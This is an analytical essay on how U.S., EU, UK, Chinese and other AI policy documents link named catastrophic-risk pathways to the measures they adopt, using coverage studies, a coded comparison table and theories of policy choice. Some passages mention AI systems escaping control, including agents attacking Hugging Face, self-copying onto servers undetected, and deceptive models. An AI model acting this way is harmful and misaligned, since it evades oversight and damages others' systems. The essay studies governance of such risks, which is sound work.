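*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) provides a more useful count. It covers the 684 U.S. federal documents in AGORA from January 2020 to January 2026 and separates brief mentions of a risk from "good coverage", which requires a clear description of measures against it. Dividing the second number by the first shows how often a document that mentions a risk also describes measures against it.

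| Risk, with the closest pathway | Documents that mention it | Documents that describe measures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (misuse) | 112 | 48 | 43% |
| Dangerous capabilities (several pathways) | 123 | 40 | 33% |
| AI pursuing its own goals (loss of control) | 38 | 10 | 26% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing) | 251 | 41 | 16% |

Misuse comes first and racing last, which fits the view that governments act most readily on dangers they already have laws and agencies for. Self-improvement is one of many items under dangerous capabilities rather than a separate category.

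The figures are rough. An appendix swaps the definitions of the misuse category and a fraud category. If the model used the swapped definitions, the misuse figure would be 62 out of 160, or 39 per cent, and the order would stay the same. The loss-of-control figure is based on so few documents that five more with measures would have raised it to 39 per cent too.

The racing figure is the most doubtful. The category is defined as races that lead developers to release unsafe systems. It would be surprising if 251 federal documents had warned of such races, since the main American strategies treat the race as a contest to win. The model probably counted many documents that only mention competition with China. If so, the share is low because most of these documents don't describe racing as a hazard, not because officials saw the hazard and ignored it.

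All 684 documents also count equally, so a narrow section of a defence bill that never passed has the same weight as a president's order to every agency.

CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which runs AGORA, looked only at laws that Congress had passed. Its *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* covers 147 enactments between January 2020 and March 2025. Few of them set performance requirements. Most commission studies, fund research or training, evaluate AI systems, bring people together or order further guidance. More of the enactments contain such strategies than mention any risk or harm. For example, Congress authorised grants for teaching AI and other technical subjects to school pupils in a military training programme, a measure that no danger named in the law can explain.

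### The table that nobody has published

AGORA has labels for both risks and strategies, which could be used to test whether documents about a particular danger favour a particular kind of measure. No published study appears to have done this. Arnold and colleagues list how problems are coupled with solutions among the questions their data could answer. ETO charts the two sets of labels separately, and Hung and colleagues cross-tabulate risks with economic sectors rather than strategies. *Regulating AI* (2026), which examines committee reports from American state legislatures, counts the risks but analyses the recommended measures separately and qualitatively. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) leaves matching measures to risks for future research.

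The calculation would be easy. A researcher would take MIT's risk ratings and AGORA's strategy labels for the same documents and count how often each strategy appears with and without each risk. The researcher would need MIT's ratings because AGORA's own risk labels come from an American framework that lists properties such as bias, safety and security. A model that helps a terrorist and a model that resists shutdown could both fall under "safety".

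Interpreting the result would be harder. AGORA's labels mostly apply to whole documents, and one document had 43 of them, so a document can be labeled with a strategy and a risk that are unrelated. The annotators also ignore text without legal effect, such as the findings at the start of a bill. This is sensible for a database of rules, but officials often name a pathway in such text. California's SB 53 mentions loss of control in its findings, and the EU AI Act does so in a recital. A good study would therefore record each provision with its stated reason.

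### Naming without binding, and binding without naming

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this test because it codes 382 separate provisions. Its sample includes the European Union, Britain, South Korea, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya, but not the United States or China.

Although Britain describes catastrophic dangers from AI in more detail than South Korea, only South Korea of the two regulates AI developers. Korea's AI law puts binding duties on the developers of very large models without naming any catastrophic danger. It refers instead to broad concerns such as critical infrastructure, public health and fundamental rights. Britain's descriptions of the dangers are fuller than any others in the sample except those in the EU's rules, but they appear only in documents that make recommendations.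 Its binding provisions are in laws on online safety and crime, and none of them puts a duty on the company that builds a model.

Schwab and colleagues also show how little we can infer from a requirement for evaluation about which danger it is meant to address. Of the 136 provisions they found on evaluation and verification, only two include tests of how much a model adds to what a user could already do, which suit misuse. Four include tests of whether people can stop or override a system, which suit loss of control. Most of the provisions would apply equally well to either danger, or to ordinary errors such as a chatbot giving bad tax advice.

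The researchers built their categories partly from the EU AI Act, so the EU was likely to look the most complete in these counts. They also chose the twenty jurisdictions deliberately, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

### Eleven documents compared

The next table applies the same idea to eleven documents from earlier sections. We coded the documents ourselves, counting a pathway only if it included both a cause and a harm, and a measure only if it was a requirement or a promise. The last column covers only legal duties on AI developers.

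| Document | Pathways named | Evaluation | Other main measures | Duty on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Misuse, loss of control | No | Joint research, further talks | No |
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Misuse, loss of control | Yes | Company reports, DNA screening, checks on cloud customers | Yes, until 2025 |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | Misuse, loss of control (generous reading) | Yes | Plan for risk thresholds | No |
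| EU AI Act and code, 2024–25 | Misuse, loss of control | Yes | Risk reduction, incident reports, security | Yes, from the Act |
| Paris, 2025 | None | No | Public-interest AI platform, observatories on work | No |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | Misuse | Yes | DNA screening, fewer rules, export controls | No |
| China's second framework, 2025 | Misuse, loss of control | Recommended only | Emergency controls, also only recommended | No |
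| SB 53, 2025 | Misuse, loss of control | Yes, under companies' own frameworks | Incident reports, whistleblower protection | Yes |
| New Delhi, 2026 | None | No | Almost none | No |
| White House accord, 2026 | None | Yes | Internal controls, board committees | No |
| UK announcement, 2026 | Self-improvement, misuse, loss of control (generous reading) | Yes | Cyber defence, proposed compact | No |

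The British row combines the prime minister's announcement with the AI Security Institute's letter and primer. The announcement alone says less about pathways to catastrophe.

Five of the seven documents that name loss of control promise or require evaluation (71 per cent), compared with two of the four that do not name it (50 per cent). The difference is in the predicted direction but means very little, because assigning the seven evaluations at random among the eleven documents would give the loss-of-control group at least five of them 47 per cent of the time.

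The gap also depends on two debatable readings. The Seoul ministers and the British package both described AI escaping human oversight but were vague about the harm. If, on a stricter reading, neither is counted as naming loss of control, the shares become three out of five (60 per cent) with the pathway and four out of six (67 per cent) without it, which reverses the relationship. Counting China's recommendation as a measure would reverse it again, to four out of five with the pathway and four out of six without it.

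The pathway named predicts DNA screening a little better. Two of the eight documents that name misuse include screening, and none of the other three do. Naming misuse may therefore be close to a precondition for screening, but it doesn't guarantee it. Both documents that include screening also come from the White House, which, unlike a summit of 28 countries, can attach conditions to federal research grants.

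The most striking difference is that three of the seven documents that name loss of control put legal duties on developers, while none of the other four do. But those three are the only documents in the table that had the legal means to do so, since the rest are declarations, strategies, guidance and pledges. A law also has to define the danger it covers, because a company can't comply with a rule about "catastrophic risk" without knowing what that is. The decision to write a binding law may therefore explain why these three documents name a pathway, rather than the reverse.

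The other pathways provide even less evidence. No document in the table names racing as a danger. The AI Action Plan treats racing as a contest and calls for acceleration, as predicted. Only the British package names self-improvement, but it sets no limit on automated research, contrary to the prediction. One case for the prediction and one against are not enough to settle whether it holds.

Adding another twenty documents of the same kind would help less than their number suggests, because officials copy from each other, as the EU did from the Bletchley Declaration and China apparently did from Biden's order. The eleven documents here share drafters, phrases and summits, so they contain much less information than eleven independent ones would. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who objected in 1889 that societies with the same custom might have borrowed it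 from one another and so could not count as separate evidence.

The documents are also not a random selection. Most are well known because they deal with catastrophic AI, so there are few documents without a named pathway to compare them with. Even a strong correlation would not show whether the pathway or the instrument came first. The table can therefore describe a pattern, but it cannot prove that naming a particular pathway led to the instrument adopted.

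### Evidence from other fields

Researchers in older fields have studied this question for longer, and some found that the way a problem is defined affects policy. *The Decline of the Death Penalty and the Discovery of Innocence* (Baumgartner, De Boef and Boydstun, 2008) followed decades of American newspaper coverage. Stories about innocent people on death row became much more common, and the tone of coverage helped to predict the number of death sentences, even after controlling for murder rates and public opinion. *Framing the Poor* (Rose and Baumgartner, 2013) found a similar link between how newspapers portrayed poor people and how generously the government spent on them.

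These studies are better than anything available for AI because they cover many years. But they measure how much governments used an instrument they already had. For example, most states with the death penalty kept it legal as the number of death sentences fell. The studies provide less evidence about how a government chooses between instruments, such as a testing requirement and a licence.

David Vogel's *National Styles of Regulation* (1986), which compares environmental policy in Britain and the United States, is more relevant to that question. Both countries had much the same problem and wanted to reduce industrial pollution, but each handled it the way it handled most things. American regulators relied on detailed rules and lawsuits, while British inspectors preferred to negotiate informally with companies. Vogel concluded that the two approaches had been about equally effective.

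Something similar may be true of AI. In 2023, Britain and the United States were worried about much the same models, but Britain set up an institute that tests models by agreement, while the United States ordered companies to file reports.

### Legal powers and existing institutions

If the pathway decided the instrument, governments that feared the same thing would do roughly the same thing. Schwab and colleagues found four very different ways of dealing with loss of control:

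- Ethics guidelines in the United Arab Emirates rule out AI that hurts or deceives humans on its own initiative.
- An assessment framework in the Australian state of New South Wales refers to limits on self-replication and to real-time kill switches.
- India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions.
- The EU's code commits companies not to proceed while the risk is unacceptable.

No two of the four share a threshold or trigger, partly because different bodies wrote them. New South Wales, for example, can give orders to its own agencies, so its framework is mandatory only for them. Still, all four are meant to keep people in charge of the system, and none requires customer checks or DNA screening. The pathway seems to have influenced what the rules are about, while the powers available to each body determined whom the rules cover and how strictly they apply.

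The same study indicates how much governments reuse existing institutions. Of the 144 bodies it identified with some role in governing general-purpose AI, 113 (78 per cent) existed before they took on that role, and only nine are dedicated AI regulators. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells firms to report suspicions that involve deepfakes. In South Korea, financial companies are asked to report serious AI incidents through their existing system for other financial incidents, because the country's AI law created no channel of its own.

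An existing reporting system also keeps its existing triggers, such as stolen personal data, an interrupted service or moved money. An AI agent might copy itself onto a bank's servers without doing any of these things, so the incident might never be reported. This is a serious weakness for loss of control in particular, since the most useful warning would come before any familiar kind of harm had occurred.

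Existing powers explain less about the choice of instrument when legislators create new powers. The EU had no office that could fine the developer of a general-purpose model until the AI Act set one up, and California had no such incident reports before SB 53. Legislators must have had some other reason to make these changes, and concern about the pathways is a plausible one.

### Politics, industry and incidents

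Comparing two governments of the same country on the same danger can show what political outlook adds. Presidents Biden and Trump both warned that AI could help people make biological weapons, and both supported DNA screening. Biden also legally required developers to report their tests, while Trump preferred voluntary reviews. Political outlook seems to affect how much governments require of companies more than which dangers they worry about.

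But it is an unreliable guide even to that. The Trump administration forced two commercial models offline in June 2026, which the Biden administration never did. British Conservatives decided not to rush into regulation, and the Labour government promised binding rules but has not introduced them. In California, the same Democratic governor vetoed one AI safety bill and signed another a year later.

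California's SB 1047 and SB 53 are a good test of industry influence. Both bills covered roughly the same dangers: weapons, cyberattacks and models acting with little human oversight. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully, and would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed before it passed, contains neither requirement. These were the measures companies disliked most, and the shutdown requirement was the one best suited to loss of control.

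New York's RAISE Act lost its ban on unsafe releases in a similar way. Companies may not be solely responsible, because both governors had doubts of their own and New York also faced the threat of a federal lawsuit. Companies also don't all want the same thing, and they don't always get what they want. Meta remains bound by the EU Act despite its objections to the code, and by September 2026 several companies were asking Congress for rules and not getting them. Industry influence therefore explains weak laws better than it explains a lack of laws.

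Recent incidents may also explain the choice of instrument. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two responses closely matched the event: the European AI Office asked developers whether their test environments could contain their models, and the White House accord included a clause about models that enter other people's systems.

However, the dates limit how much incidents can explain. The EU and California both passed their rules on loss of control before July 2026, when there was much less to react to. Neither Congress nor the British Parliament has passed a law on it since then, despite the most serious escapes so far. Incidents seem to change what officials ask about and how urgently, but so far they have been neither necessary nor sufficient for a binding law.

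### Solutions waiting for a problem

All of these explanations assume that officials start with a problem and then look for a remedy. Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen questioned this in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (1972), which drew on how universities make decisions. In their model, problems, solutions, participants and occasions for a decision arrive largely independently of one another, as if thrown into a bin. An organisation's decisions depend heavily on what happens to be in the bin at the time, including "solutions looking for issues to which they might be the answer". John Kingdon later adapted the idea to American government, describing advocates who keep a favoured proposal ready until a crisis or an election creates an opening.

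In a famous case from American drug law, a disaster helped to pass a rule that was mainly aimed at something else. Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating the drug industry in 1959, mainly because of high prices. In 1962 Americans learned that the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly abroad, and Congress passed a version of Kefauver's bill within months. The law required companies to prove that new drugs work. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, but it was unsafe, and an American official had already kept it off the market under a 1938 safety law. Many people think the 1962 requirement was a good rule.

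DNA screening and the cybersecurity bill in Burnham's response to the warning about self-improvement both fit this model well. Both proposals were older than the AI warnings that officials used to justify them. Company safety frameworks also existed before Europe and California wrote them into law.

A government facing a new danger would be foolish to ignore a policy tool it has already tested. Reusing a tool is more troubling when it doesn't fit the danger, as with the British bill, which does not cover automated AI research.

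Some measures are hard to explain as holdovers from earlier policy. The EU code's rule on models that copy their own weights and SB 53's clause on deceptive models had no obvious use before people began to worry about loss of control, and neither would do much against an ordinary criminal. Both are small parts of long documents, but they are the best evidence that the pathway a document names sometimes shapes the measures it adopts.

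### When the tool comes before the danger

More cynically, officials may choose a tool first and then name whichever danger justifies it. Pathways and measures would still be correlated, but because the choice of measure determined which pathway officials named. A ministry that wanted to subsidise domestic chipmakers could start warning about foreign AI, and a researcher who compared its warnings with its spending would find that they matched.

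Fairly direct evidence supports a milder form of this, in which the available legal power shapes how officials describe the danger. Biden's order treated safety reports as a question of defence supplies, and the EU defined systemic risk partly by its effect on the internal market. European legislators wrote what their powers allowed, so their definition does not show their main reason for fearing human extinction.

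Motives are harder to establish. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 before anyone publicly explained the danger. One would expect that order of events if officials wanted to act against Anthropic and needed a reason, or if they had secret evidence, and the public record does not show which explanation is right.

China's first AI safety framework lists foreign chip restrictions among the risks of AI, which raises a similar question about whether risks were chosen to suit trade policy. But it also describes AI escaping human control, which serves no obvious trade purpose, so the entry on chips is not a reason to dismiss the rest.

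If the stated danger is the real reason for a measure, the measure should change when the stated danger does. But American DNA screening continued after its official justification moved from AI to the safety of biological research, and Britain's institute kept testing models for signs of escape after ministers began to emphasise crime and national security. Both measures had support that did not depend on the reason officials were giving at the time.

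Biden's reporting duty had no such support. It ended on the first day of the next presidency, although nobody had shown that models had become less dangerous. Six months later, the new government's own plan warned about weapons and cyberattacks.
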